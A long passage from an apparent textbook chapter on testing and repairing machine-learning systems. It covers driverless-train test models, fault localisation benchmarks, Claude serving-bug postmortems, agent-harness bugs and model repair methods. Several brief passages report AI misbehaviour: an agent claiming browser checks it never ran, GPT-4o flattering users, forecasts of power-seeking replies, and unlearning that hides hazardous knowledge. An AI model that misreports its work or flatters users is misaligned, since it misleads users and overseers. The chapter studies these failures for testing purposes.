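For a driverless train, the conditions of use include weather, track, signals and people, which affect each other. In September 2026, Wiesbrock published a proposal to model these conditions explicitly. The tester writes an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties, such as strong or weak wind. Every combination of properties is a class of situations. The tester then states how common each property is and describes the dependencies between them, for example that temperatures are higher in summer.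 An algorithm fills in the remaining probabilities, and the tester draws test cases at random from the finished model.

The tester should keep dividing a class until every situation in it is about equally likely to cause a failure. Wiesbrock admits nobody can do this fully in practice, but argues that even a rough model of the conditions is better than none.

Experiments in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) give the approach some support. They used a model that recognises attributes of pedestrians, and the developer's accuracy figure for it was about 95.5 percent. Test sets that weighted every combination of attributes equally produced clearly different figures. Test sets that reflected how common each attribute was came closer to the developer's figure, and modelling the dependencies between attributes brought them closer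 still. Frequencies taken from the dataset and frequencies estimated by the testers gave similar results, which is encouraging because testers often have only estimates. But all of the test images came from the training data, so the experiments show that the method can reproduce a developer's figure, which is easier than predicting performance in a new place.

They also work through a stopping rule for a claimed failure rate of 5 percent, plus or minus half a percentage point, which requires 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. That limit is 5.5 percent of the tests, so a system with a true failure rate of 5.5 percent would pass about half the time. A team that needs to be confident that the true rate is below 5.5 percent would have to allow fewer failures.

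A model of the conditions also lets testers set requirements for particular groups. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the train roughly meets the requirement even though it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Applying the limit to each group separately would fix this, but by the rule of three it would take 300 million tests without a failure for each group. Wiesbrock suggests using simulation to obtain large numbers of tests, but testers would then have to accept the differences between rendered and real scenes.

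### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Since ordinary sampling needs so many tests, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from a much smaller sample. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe reply once may later get a harmful one. The researchers call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If a tester samples one reply per request, a request with a probability of one in a million looks like one with a probability of zero. For a specific harmful reply, however, the tester can calculate the probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the reply to appear.

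The forecast uses the requests in the sample that are most likely to produce the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest probability that any single request produces it, −ln p falls roughly as a power of the number of requests. Suppose p is one in a million among 100 requests and one in a thousand among 10,000. The hundredfold increase in requests has halved −ln p, from 13.8 to 6.9. If the pattern continues, another hundredfold increase, to a million requests, will halve it again to about 3.5, and the worst request will produce the behaviour about 3 percent of the time.

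The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as the tests had used, for behaviours that included seeking power and helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. They have an advantage over the rule of three, which ignores how close the model came to failing the tests it passed. But the tester has to name the behaviour in advance, and the sample still has to resemble real use. If people who want to misuse the model write kinds of requests that the sample lacks, the worst request may be far more dangerous than forecast.

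### What standards ask for

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a 2025 overview of AI system testing, applies the general software-testing standards of the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series to AI. It is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses for subjects that are still developing and that has less standing than a full international standard. Under the 29119 series, teams base their testing on risk and state their completion criteria in a test plan. Each team therefore chooses its own figure, whereas the space standard fixes statement coverage at 100 percent. Wiesbrock suggests agreeing on the figure with the customer before development starts, by adding a required failure rate and a level of statistical confidence to the model of operating conditions.

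## Testing and fixing the code around the model

The training program, the libraries, the serving code and the code that connects a language model to its tools are all ordinary software. Unit tests, code review and patches work on this code much as they do on the fare function, so conventional methods carry over best here. Noticing a fault is often the hard part, because it may only make the model or its answers slightly worse.

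### What goes wrong in training programs

Suppose a program trains a single weight w to minimise the loss w². At each step it subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient, which is 2w:

w ← w − η × 2w = (1 − 2η)w.

The best value of w is 0. If w starts at 1 and η is 0.1, w falls below 0.0001 within 50 steps. If η is 0.001, w is still about 0.9 after 50 steps. If η is 1, w alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The program runs without an error message in all three cases, although only the first brings w close to 0 in that time. A fault such as data of the wrong shape is easier to notice because it usually stops the program at once.

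Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues catalogued mistakes like these in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019). They read 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues, interviewed 20 developers, and checked the result with 21 others, according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024). The taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five groups: the structure of the model, its training, the arrays of numbers that go into it, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the deep-learning library. DeepCrime plants faults modelled on entries in this taxonomy.

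Many of the faults are poor hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts 25 faults from an existing collection into the taxonomy. Seven are wrong hyperparameters, five are wrong activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output), and three are missing data-preparation steps. Only one is a wrong array shape. These proportions don't show how often developers make each mistake, because the researchers selected the faults for an experiment.

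### Finding the faulty setting

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of finding which setting makes a trained model perform badly. The comparison used 22 faulty training programs, 13 with a single fault planted by DeepCrime and nine with real faults from Stack Overflow. The real ones came from a collection of 58. Kim and colleagues discarded the rest because they could not reproduce the fault or because the published fix made no significant difference.

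The five methods work quite differently:

- Neuralint checks the program against 23 rules without training anything.
- DeepDiagnosis watches one training run for known symptoms in the loss, weights and gradients.
- UMLAUT combines checks on the program with checks during training.
- DeepFD trains the program 20 times and passes measurements from the runs to classifiers, which have learned from other programs with planted faults.
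- GPT-4 receives the code and a description of the task, and lists possible causes. One of the researchers matched its answers to fault types by hand.

The results are scored by recall, the share of the real faults that a method reports, and precision, the share of the reported faults that are real. If a program has a wrong learning rate and a wrong loss function, and a tool reports faults in the loss function, the batch size and the optimiser, its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/3.

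| Method | Recall, original fix only | Precision, original fix only | Recall, alternative fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

GPT-4's long answers helped its recall. They listed 6.5 possible causes on average, about four of which corresponded to a definite type of fault. But naming four of the benchmark's 16 types at random would find a single planted fault only a quarter of the time, and GPT-4 found all 13. It did less well on the real faults, with a recall of 0.62 before alternative fixes were counted. DeepFD's score also somewhat overstates its performance, because it can report a wrong activation function without identifying the layer.

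#### Why several fixes can be right

The last column of the table is higher because a bad training program can often be fixed in more than one way. In the one-weight example with η = 1, the developer can either lower the learning rate to 0.1 or keep it at 1 and change the loss from w² to w²/2. With the second fix, the gradient is w instead of 2w, so the first step takes the weight to 0. A tool that identifies the loss function as the fault is therefore as correct as one that identifies the learning rate. But if the developer lowered the learning rate and the benchmark records only that fix, the first tool's answer will be marked wrong.

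Kim and colleagues searched for such alternatives. Starting from each faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, trained every variant ten times, and continued from the best variants that did at least as well as their parent. They accepted a variant as a fix if it performed as well on average as the original fix. They searched for up to 48 hours per program and found an average of 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one.

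They then scored each tool against the accepted fix closest to its answer. This is fairer than accepting only one fix, but it is also lenient. One fault in a classifier of handwritten digits had 291 alternative fixes, so a tool had many chances to match one. The ranking of the five methods stayed the same.

### Repairing the training program

Kim and colleagues tested repair methods on 30 faulty programs, 21 with planted faults and nine with real ones. AutoTrainer monitors training for five symptoms, such as a loss that swings up and down, and tries its built-in remedies one by one. The hyperparameter optimisers HEBO and BOHB build a statistical model of how settings affect performance and use it to choose which settings to try next. Random search tries settings without learning from earlier attempts. The search methods could run for 20 times as long as the faulty program took to train once.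 GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo proposed settings without any training runs to guide them.

The researchers counted how many programs each method improved by a statistically significant amount. They also calculated an improvement rate,

IR = (M_patch − M_fault) / (M_fix − M_fault),

where the three values of M are the performance of the patched program, the faulty program and the original fix. If a faulty program reaches 50 percent accuracy, the original fix reaches 80 and the patch reaches 65, the rate is 0.5.

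| Method | Programs improved, of 30 | Median improvement rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 28 | 0.95 to 1.0 |
| HEBO | 19 | 0.55 |
| BOHB | 19 | 0.45 |
| Random search | 17 | 0.55 |
| AutoTrainer | 10 | 0.18 |

AutoTrainer could run on only 21 of the programs because it does not support models that predict a quantity instead of a class. It improved fewer than half of those 21.

#### Why random search did so well

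Random search benefits from the abundance of good fixes. If 5 percent of all combinations of settings repair a program, 20 random attempts will include at least one of them 64 percent of the time, and 50 attempts will do so 92 percent of the time. The optimisers use some of their attempts to learn which settings matter. Kim and colleagues suspect that the optimisers did worse here than in earlier studies, where they beat random search, because they had about 15 settings to adjust instead of six. With 50 times the training time, random search improved 23 programs, and HEBO did slightly better.

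On one real fault, the searches improved accuracy more than the developer's fix did. The faulty program had an accuracy of 28 percent, the published fix raised it to 35 percent, and random search raised it to 57 percent.

The patches from random search and the optimisers are hard to learn from, though, because they typically changed 80 to 90 percent of the settings, far more than the original fixes did. A developer who receives such a patch has a better model but still doesn't know what was wrong. Tools that repair conventional programs often remove the unnecessary changes afterwards. Doing this for a model would mean retraining it many times, and Kim and colleagues describe the approach as unexplored.

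#### What the GPT models were doing

The count of 28 out of 30 overstates how much repairing the GPT models did. The 21 planted faults are in only four programs, and each model's patches had the same average score for every fault in a program. For example, GPT-4 reached 81 percent accuracy on all seven faulty versions of a program that sorts Reuters news stories, with faults that included the learning rate and the loss function. The prompt did not point out the fault, and pointing it out had made little difference in preliminary trials. The models were probably recommending a sensible configuration for a familiar task, which works but is more like configuring the program from scratch than diagnosing its fault.

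Familiarity with the datasets may also have helped the models. Handwritten digits and Reuters stories are standard teaching examples, and good settings for them are easy to find online, although Kim and colleagues note that the planted faults themselves cannot have been in the models' training data.

The failures fit this explanation. In one real program where only the learning rate was wrong, random search reduced the average error from 7.2 to 0.9, while GPT-4 reduced it only to 4.2. A suitable learning rate for an unfamiliar problem is easier to find by trying several than by guessing once. Another real program stayed at about 10 percent accuracy with every method, although the developer's fix reached 99 percent. That fix included a change to how the program prepared its data, which none of the methods could make.

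Kim and colleagues also warn that most of the real faults collected so far are simple and often come from toy programs trained on small or randomly generated data. On the largest image classifier, only the GPT models repaired all three planted faults. Those models are now several generations old, and a current model that can run the training program, read the results and try again should do better, particularly on faults such as a wrong learning rate.

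### Comparing back ends to test the libraries

A training program can be correct and still give wrong results because of the library it calls. Differential testing works well for finding these faults because the same calculation exists in several versions, which should all give nearly the same results. Libraries offer the same operations on several back ends (versions of the code for different kinds of chip), and compilers rewrite a model's calculations to make them faster.

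A library fuzzer generates a small random model in which the output of each layer fits the next, since the library would otherwise reject the model before calculating anything. It runs the model on two back ends, or with and without the compiler's optimisations, and compares the outputs. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, or if one run crashes, the fuzzer or a developer removes parts of the model until only the operations that cause the problem remain. The library's maintainers can then confirm or reject the bug. Audee found its bugs through comparisons of this kind.

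The tolerance is necessary because chips round differently. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the representable numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart. It stores both 0.300 and 0.301 as 0.30078, while the more precise 32-bit format keeps them distinct. A tolerance that is too tight reports every such rounding difference as a fault, and one that is too loose hides real faults. Small rounding differences can matter a great deal when the next step of a program picks the largest number in a list, because they can change which number it picks.

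### Three bugs in the serving of Claude

Faults outside a model's weights can noticeably worsen its answers. Between August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic was running Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it had to check every change on three kinds of hardware.

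**Routing.** On August 5, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. The bug affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16 percent. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users got bad results repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

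**Corrupted output.** On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. An optimisation then sometimes gave a high probability to a token (a word or part of a word) that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault, a compiler bug, took the longest chain of events to produce. Claude generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token and picking at random from the most likely ones, according to their probabilities. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. The model calculated probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time, so different steps identified different tokens as the most likely. For example, if one step finds a maximum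 of 0.301 at 32 bits and another keeps only tokens that reach that maximum, a top token stored as 0.30078 is dropped.

The engineers added a workaround for the precision problem. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the problem's cause and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly. The operation is supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

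#### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group, but the evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting. This can happen when a bug affects too few requests to change the overall score much. Suppose a bug lowers a model's benchmark accuracy from 80 to 70 percent on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8 percent of requests, the overall score falls by 0.08 points. If it affects 16 percent, as in its worst hour, the score falls by 1.6 points. The margin of error on 1,000 questions is about ±2.5 points, so the benchmark would probably not reveal the bug even then.

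Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept its scores up. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports together looked like random variation. Anthropic also acknowledges that it relied too much on noisy evaluations and did not immediately connect the jump in complaints on August 29 with the change in load balancing.

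Users' reports led to the investigation in late August, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, credits detailed reports with helping to isolate the bugs. The engineers corrected the routing and withdrew the faulty TPU configuration. They first noticed the compiler bug in a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and later recognised it in complaints about Claude Opus 3. They couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. The bug was hard to study because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. They eventually reduced it to a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU, which is the same comparison a library fuzzer makes.

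Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the production servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests" and by the plan to rely even more on evaluations. The criticism is mostly fair, because a test comparing approximate with exact top-k on the same numbers has a definite right answer and doesn't depend on whether Claude recovers from a mistake. But one such test could easily have missed a bug that appeared only at some batch sizes, so the engineers would have needed many generated tests.

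### Software built around language models

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser. The code around the model, called the harness, sends the model its instructions, interprets the replies, runs the tools and decides how much of the history to keep. Some harnesses are large. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) mentions one with 200,000 lines.

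Some bugs in agents come from the harness alone, and conventional debugging suits these. Others appear only when the model gives a particular kind of reply and the harness handles it badly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from four projects (Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI) and found 255 bugs of the second kind.

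| Symptom | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Silent error: a plausible but wrong result | 108 |
| Crash | 71 |
| Error message in place of a normal reply | 34 |
| Endless retrying | 33 |
| Hanging | 9 |

In one silent error, the harness shortened a long history and left out the edits that the agent had already made. The agent then drew up a new plan as if it had just started. In another, the agent reported running checks in a browser, but the harness had no record of them and the user had never given the agent access to the tools. The final message looked fine, so a tester would have had to compare it with the log of tool calls to find the error.

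People can also disagree about who should fix such a bug. Chen and colleagues found that users often asked for a safeguard in the harness, while developers sometimes blamed the model. Adding a safeguard is usually more practical, since most teams can edit their harness but cannot retrain the model.

#### What agent projects test

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai and Shin, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. The projects mostly restricted high-risk actions and checked that basic functions worked. They did not consistently check whether an agent stayed within its limits when one task combined untrusted input, the model's decisions, stored data and outside services.

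Prompts, the written instructions to the model, are an especially large gap in testing. Developers commonly replace the model in their tests with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed reply. This makes the tests cheap and repeatable, and works well for checking how the harness handles that reply. But the mock returns the same reply whatever the prompt contains, so deleting half the instructions wouldn't make a test fail. To test a prompt, a team has to run the real model on many tasks and compare the results statistically.

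Even that can miss a harmful change, as Anthropic found in April 2026. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, it added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic took the line out four days after releasing it. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes this prompt.

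The same investigation uncovered a more conventional bug. Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead it discarded the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Conventional tests can miss a fault in ordinary code when nobody has written a test for the situation that triggers it, as with the fare function.

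#### Can coding agents fix agents?

Coding agents now repair a lot of conventional software, but they did much worse on harnesses in one benchmark. In *Can Agent Fix Agent Issues?*, Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AgentIssue-Bench to test coding agents on harnesses. The best agent fixed 4.67 percent of the problems, compared with 40.67 percent for general software bugs. The benchmark is small, with 43 harness bugs by Cheng and colleagues' count, and reproducing them took about 150 hours of manual work.

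Cheng and colleagues automated that work. Their tool, AgentBug-Smith, finds reports of harness bugs that developers have since fixed, builds an environment in which the agent can run, and writes a test. The test must fail on the old code in the way the report describes and pass on the fixed code. The tool may mock the model or the network but not the code under test. With its best language model, it reproduced 63 of 225 bugs (28 percent), while the better of two tools designed for general software reproduced 31. Only 47 percent of the reports had a fix that included the developer's own test, so developers apparently make many harness fixes without adding a test.

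The benchmark has 200 bugs, mostly in large projects, and half of the developers' fixes changed more than 100 lines. Cheng and colleagues ran three coding agents on it.

| Coding agent | Patch passes the test | Patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 19.5% | 9.0% |
| OpenHands | 17.5% | 8.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The gap between the columns comes from manual inspection, which found that more than half of mini-SWE-agent's passing patches did not do the same thing as the developer's fix. Some of these patches may still have been acceptable, as with the alternative fixes for training programs, but passing one test is weak evidence of a good repair.

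Cheng and colleagues also had a language model write general advice from 121 of the bugs, and gave it to mini-SWE-agent for the other 79. The number of correct fixes rose from one to six of the 79, an increase of 6.32 percentage points. The result is promising, but with so few fixes it is far from settled.

These scores are probably a poor guide to how well the best current coding agents would do. All three agents tested ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and the 40.67 percent for general software was published earlier, not measured in the same experiment. A newer model did better in the one comparison that Anthropic reports. Its engineers asked two versions of Claude to review the code change behind the forgetful sessions, along with the related code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug that Opus 4.6 missed.

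## Containing a failure and retraining the model

When a deployed model fails, its developers usually limit the harm before they try to repair the model, because retraining can take weeks and the cause may still be unknown. Engineers call this containment. Operators of conventional software also contain failures, for example by withdrawing a bad release before anyone has found the faulty line of code. Programmers can usually replace such a stopgap with a patch fairly soon, but the developers of a learned system may keep theirs for years.

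### Ways to limit the harm

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version of the model or its settings, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. This works only if the earlier version did not have the failure, and users lose any improvements the update made.

A filter checks each output and blocks those it classifies as bad before users see them. Like any test oracle, it can miss bad outputs and block good ones. When bad outputs are rare, most of the outputs it blocks may be good, just as most of a judge model's alarms can be false.

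Adding an instruction to the prompt is faster still, because it needs no training. When OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins far too often in its coding tool Codex, it added an instruction against this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin mentions back. So the habit is hidden only when the prompt includes the instruction. A new instruction can also make a product worse, as the word limit did to Claude Code.

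Developers can also remove a capability, for example by switching off a tool or deleting a label from the list of possible outputs. This is the most dependable measure because it doesn't rely on detecting the bad cases, but it blocks the good cases too.

Except for rolling back to an earlier model, these measures do not change the weights. The fault remains and can cause the same failure in another product that uses the model without the filter or the instruction.

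### The gorilla label in Google Photos

In May 2015 Google released Photos, an app that labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised. According to The New York Times (2023), it stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem.

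More than two years later, WIRED tested the app on 40,000 images that included many animals. It was good at finding pandas and poodles, but returned "no results" for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". In May 2023, eight years after the original failure, PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* reported that searches for gorillas still didn't work.

Blocking the label was a sensible first step. Suppose the model correctly labels 900 pictures of gorillas and wrongly applies the same label to 20 pictures of people. The block prevents 20 insults but also removes 900 correct labels, so it is justified if one insult is worse than 45 missing labels, and few people would dispute that it is.

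The same reasoning helps explain why a block can stay in place after the fault is fixed. If retraining reduced the 20 insults to one, keeping the block would still be right for anyone who thinks one insult is worse than 900 missing labels. It is also hard to show that the error is gone. By the rule of three, if a model makes no mistakes in a test on 3 million photos of people, the test only shows that the error rate is probably below one in a million. WIRED put the number of users at 500 million. If each had ten photos of people, a rate of one in a million would mean 5,000 wrong labels.

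The block did not correct the model's confusion, though. A network that mistakes some people for gorillas could make the same mistake in a feature that groups similar pictures without naming them. Users who searched for their photos of gorillas also got no results. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had made progress on the model, because a blocked search returns nothing whether or not the model has been repaired. The press tests are therefore good evidence only that the block was in place until at least 2023.

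Developers can go further and try to remove a capability from the weights through additional training, which researchers call unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, even changing the weights can leave the knowledge in the model, as blocking a label does.

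### What developers lack when they look for the cause

Once the harm is under control, somebody has to find out why the model failed. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary engineer whose document classifier is losing accuracy. Monitoring tools show that the incoming documents have changed and that the importance of different features has become inconsistent. They don't show what caused the drop or how to fix it, and the engineer spends weeks retraining the model and adjusting settings.

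Zohra and Johnson then asked people who maintain neural networks about their experience. The results are preliminary. They had interviewed four of the 228 people who signed up. All four were academic researchers, and only one also mentioned industry experience.

The interviewees found existing tools useful for building and training models but much less useful for explaining failures. They relied on print statements, logs and small tests, and one had written scripts that record the details of every failure in a table. They also complained that tutorials teach people how to build models on clean example data but rarely how to debug them.

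One interviewee wanted a tool that would recommend a remedy, such as a lower learning rate when the loss on test data keeps rising. AutoTrainer does something similar for training programs, with limited success. Other interviewees doubted that a single tool could handle testing, debugging and repair. A tool that does more relies on more assumptions about the data, so one of them stops being true sooner.

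An interviewee also described a complete repair of a model that was especially bad at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group. The interviewee found other datasets with many such names and retrained the model. This is the simplest form of repair through data, in which developers work out what the failures have in common, find more examples of that kind, and train again. Researchers have tried to automate each of these steps.

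### Tracing a failure to training examples

Data attribution means finding the training examples that led to a particular output. The obvious method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes, but testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Suppose one example, z, counts slightly more than the others, by an amount ε. The best weights then shift at the rate

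dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which shows how that loss changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which shows how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a failing input t gives the influence of z on that failure:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

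Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t)/n. If the influence is large and positive, the example made the failure worse.

For example, suppose a model predicts delivery times with a single number w, the same for every parcel, and its loss is (w − z)²/2. The best w is then the average of the training examples, and H is 1. There are 100 examples with an average of 4 days, but one of them is a typing error, 13.9 instead of 3.9. A new parcel takes 2 days, so the loss on it is 2. The gradient is 4 − 2 = 2 for the new parcel and 4 − 13.9 = −9.9 for the typing error, which gives an influence of 19.8. Removing the typing error should therefore lower the loss by 0.198. Actually removing it gives w = 3.9 and a loss of 1.805, a fall of 0.195, which is close to the estimate. A correct example of 3 days has an influence of −2, so removing it would raise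 the loss by about 0.02.

For a real network, the procedure is:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the failing input.
2. Estimate the product of H⁻¹ and that gradient.
3. Multiply the result by the gradient of every training example and rank the examples.
4. Have a person inspect the highest-ranked examples and correct or remove the bad ones.
5. Retrain the model.

This requires the weights and all of the training data. The Hessian of a model with a million weights has 10^12 entries, which would fill 4 terabytes at four bytes each. For a language model with 7 billion weights, it has about 5 × 10^19 entries, too many for anyone to store. Approximations avoid building the matrix, but step 3 still needs a gradient for every training example, which takes most of the computation of one complete pass through the training data.

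The estimates also become less reliable for large networks. The formula assumes that training reached an exact minimum and that the loss rises in every direction from it. Developers usually stop training before that point, and many changes to a large network's weights barely affect the loss, so H has no usable inverse. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes the calculation possible but introduces an error. Faults in data also tend to involve many examples, and removing them all can move the weights too far for an estimate based on tiny changes. Two training runs on the same data also produce different networks, and this variation can easily hide the effect of one example. Influence functions are therefore more useful for suggesting which examples to inspect than for proving what caused a failure.

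### Retraining on examples like the failures

A team can look for new examples that would improve the model without first finding out which old ones harmed it. HUDD, one of the methods that You and colleagues compared, starts by grouping the failures using heatmaps, which show how strongly each part of an image or of the network contributed to an output.

1. Run the model on labelled images and collect the failures.
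2. Compute a heatmap inside the network for each failure.
3. Group failures with similar heatmaps into clusters.
4. Identify representative failures in each cluster.
5. Search a separate pool of images for ones that resemble the representatives.
6. Retrain the model with those images.

A pedestrian detector's failures might form one cluster of images of people at night and another of people half hidden by parked cars. An engineer can then look at a few clusters instead of hundreds of failures. HUDD needs access to the network's internals and a pool that contains the right kind of images. If the pool has no labels, a person has to add them. Comparing 1,000 heatmaps in pairs takes 499,500 comparisons, but each one takes little computation, so labelling and retraining usually require the most resources.

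HUDD treats the clusters as root causes, which is a little optimistic, because a cluster shows only that the network processed certain failures in a similar way. It does not show whether the training data had too few such images, wrong labels or some other fault. Adding images of people at night, for example, will help if there were too few but may not if the labels were wrong.

When no suitable pool of examples exists, developers can generate new ones. DeepRepair does this with style transfer, which gives one image the look of another while keeping the first image's content.

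1. Collect images that the model gets wrong.
2. Train a style-transfer model on what those images have in common, such as fog.
3. Apply the style to ordinary training images and keep their labels.
4. Fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training, on the new images.

DeepRepair requires someone to be able to continue the network's training, but not to inspect its internals. It also requires failing images, the original training data and enough computing power to train a second model. It suits failures caused by an image's appearance, such as blur, fog or poor light. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs because the training data contained none, redrawing the old images in a new style won't add any. Strong changes of style can also make an image unrecognisable, so that its old label is wrong, as can happen with generated tests.

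FSGMix needs only a small sample of failures to decide how to alter the training images. It then makes two altered versions of each one, so 50,000 images become 150,000. HybridRepair looks for regions where the training data is sparse and asks people to label new examples only there.

### Changing the objective or moving the weights

Most data repairs start after a failure. Editable Training instead trains the model in advance so that its mistakes will be easy to correct.

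1. Choose an editing procedure, such as a few gradient steps on one wrongly classified input.
2. During training, repeatedly try the procedure on a temporary copy of the weights.
3. Measure whether the edit worked and how much it changed the outputs for other inputs.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the model does its task well and future edits work with little disturbance.
5. After deployment, apply the editing procedure whenever someone reports a wrong output.

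In symbols, the training objective has the form

L_task(θ) + a × L_edit(θ′) + b × D(θ, θ′),

where θ′ are the weights after the trial edit, L_edit is the loss on the corrected input and D measures how far the outputs for other inputs have moved. The constants a and b set the balance. For the two-weight classifier, changing the second weight to −0.5 repaired (1, 3) but broke (1, 3.5), while −0.6 got both right. With D in the objective, training favours weights from which an edit ends up somewhere like −0.6.

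A team that already has a trained model must train it again to benefit from Editable Training, and each training step takes longer because it includes trial edits. The method is reasonable for a model that will need many small corrections, but it requires a lot of extra training to fix a single failure.

Apricot uses the weights of other models to guide the repair. It relies on the idea that models trained on different parts of the data make different mistakes.

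1. Divide the training set into several subsets.
2. Train a submodel with the same structure on each subset.
3. For each failure, find out which submodels get it right and which get it wrong.
4. Move the original model's weights towards those of the successful submodels and away from those of the others.

Suppose the two-weight classifier again gets (1, 3) wrong with weights of 2 and −1. One submodel has a second weight of −0.6 and gets the input right, and another has −1.2 and gets it wrong. In a simple version of the rule, each step adds 0.3, half the difference between those two values, to the second weight. The first step takes it to −0.7, which gives (1, 3) a score of −0.1, so the output is still wrong. The second step takes it to −0.4. This repairs (1, 3) but breaks (1, 3.5), because the step was too large.

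Apricot needs the original training data. With ten non-overlapping subsets, training the submodels takes about as much computation as training the original model again, and the team has to store ten extra models. The submodels' weights also need to be comparable. Two networks can do the same task with their neurons in a different order, in which case moving one network's weights towards the other's makes little sense.

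You and colleagues found that methods for repairing models work less well on larger and more complex models. They also cite an interview study in which practitioners said that industry does not use such methods. One reason was that researchers had tested the methods on different datasets and in different ways, sometimes using part of the test data to make the repair. Practitioners also feared that correcting errors would damage other properties, such as fairness.

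### A training reward that favoured goblins

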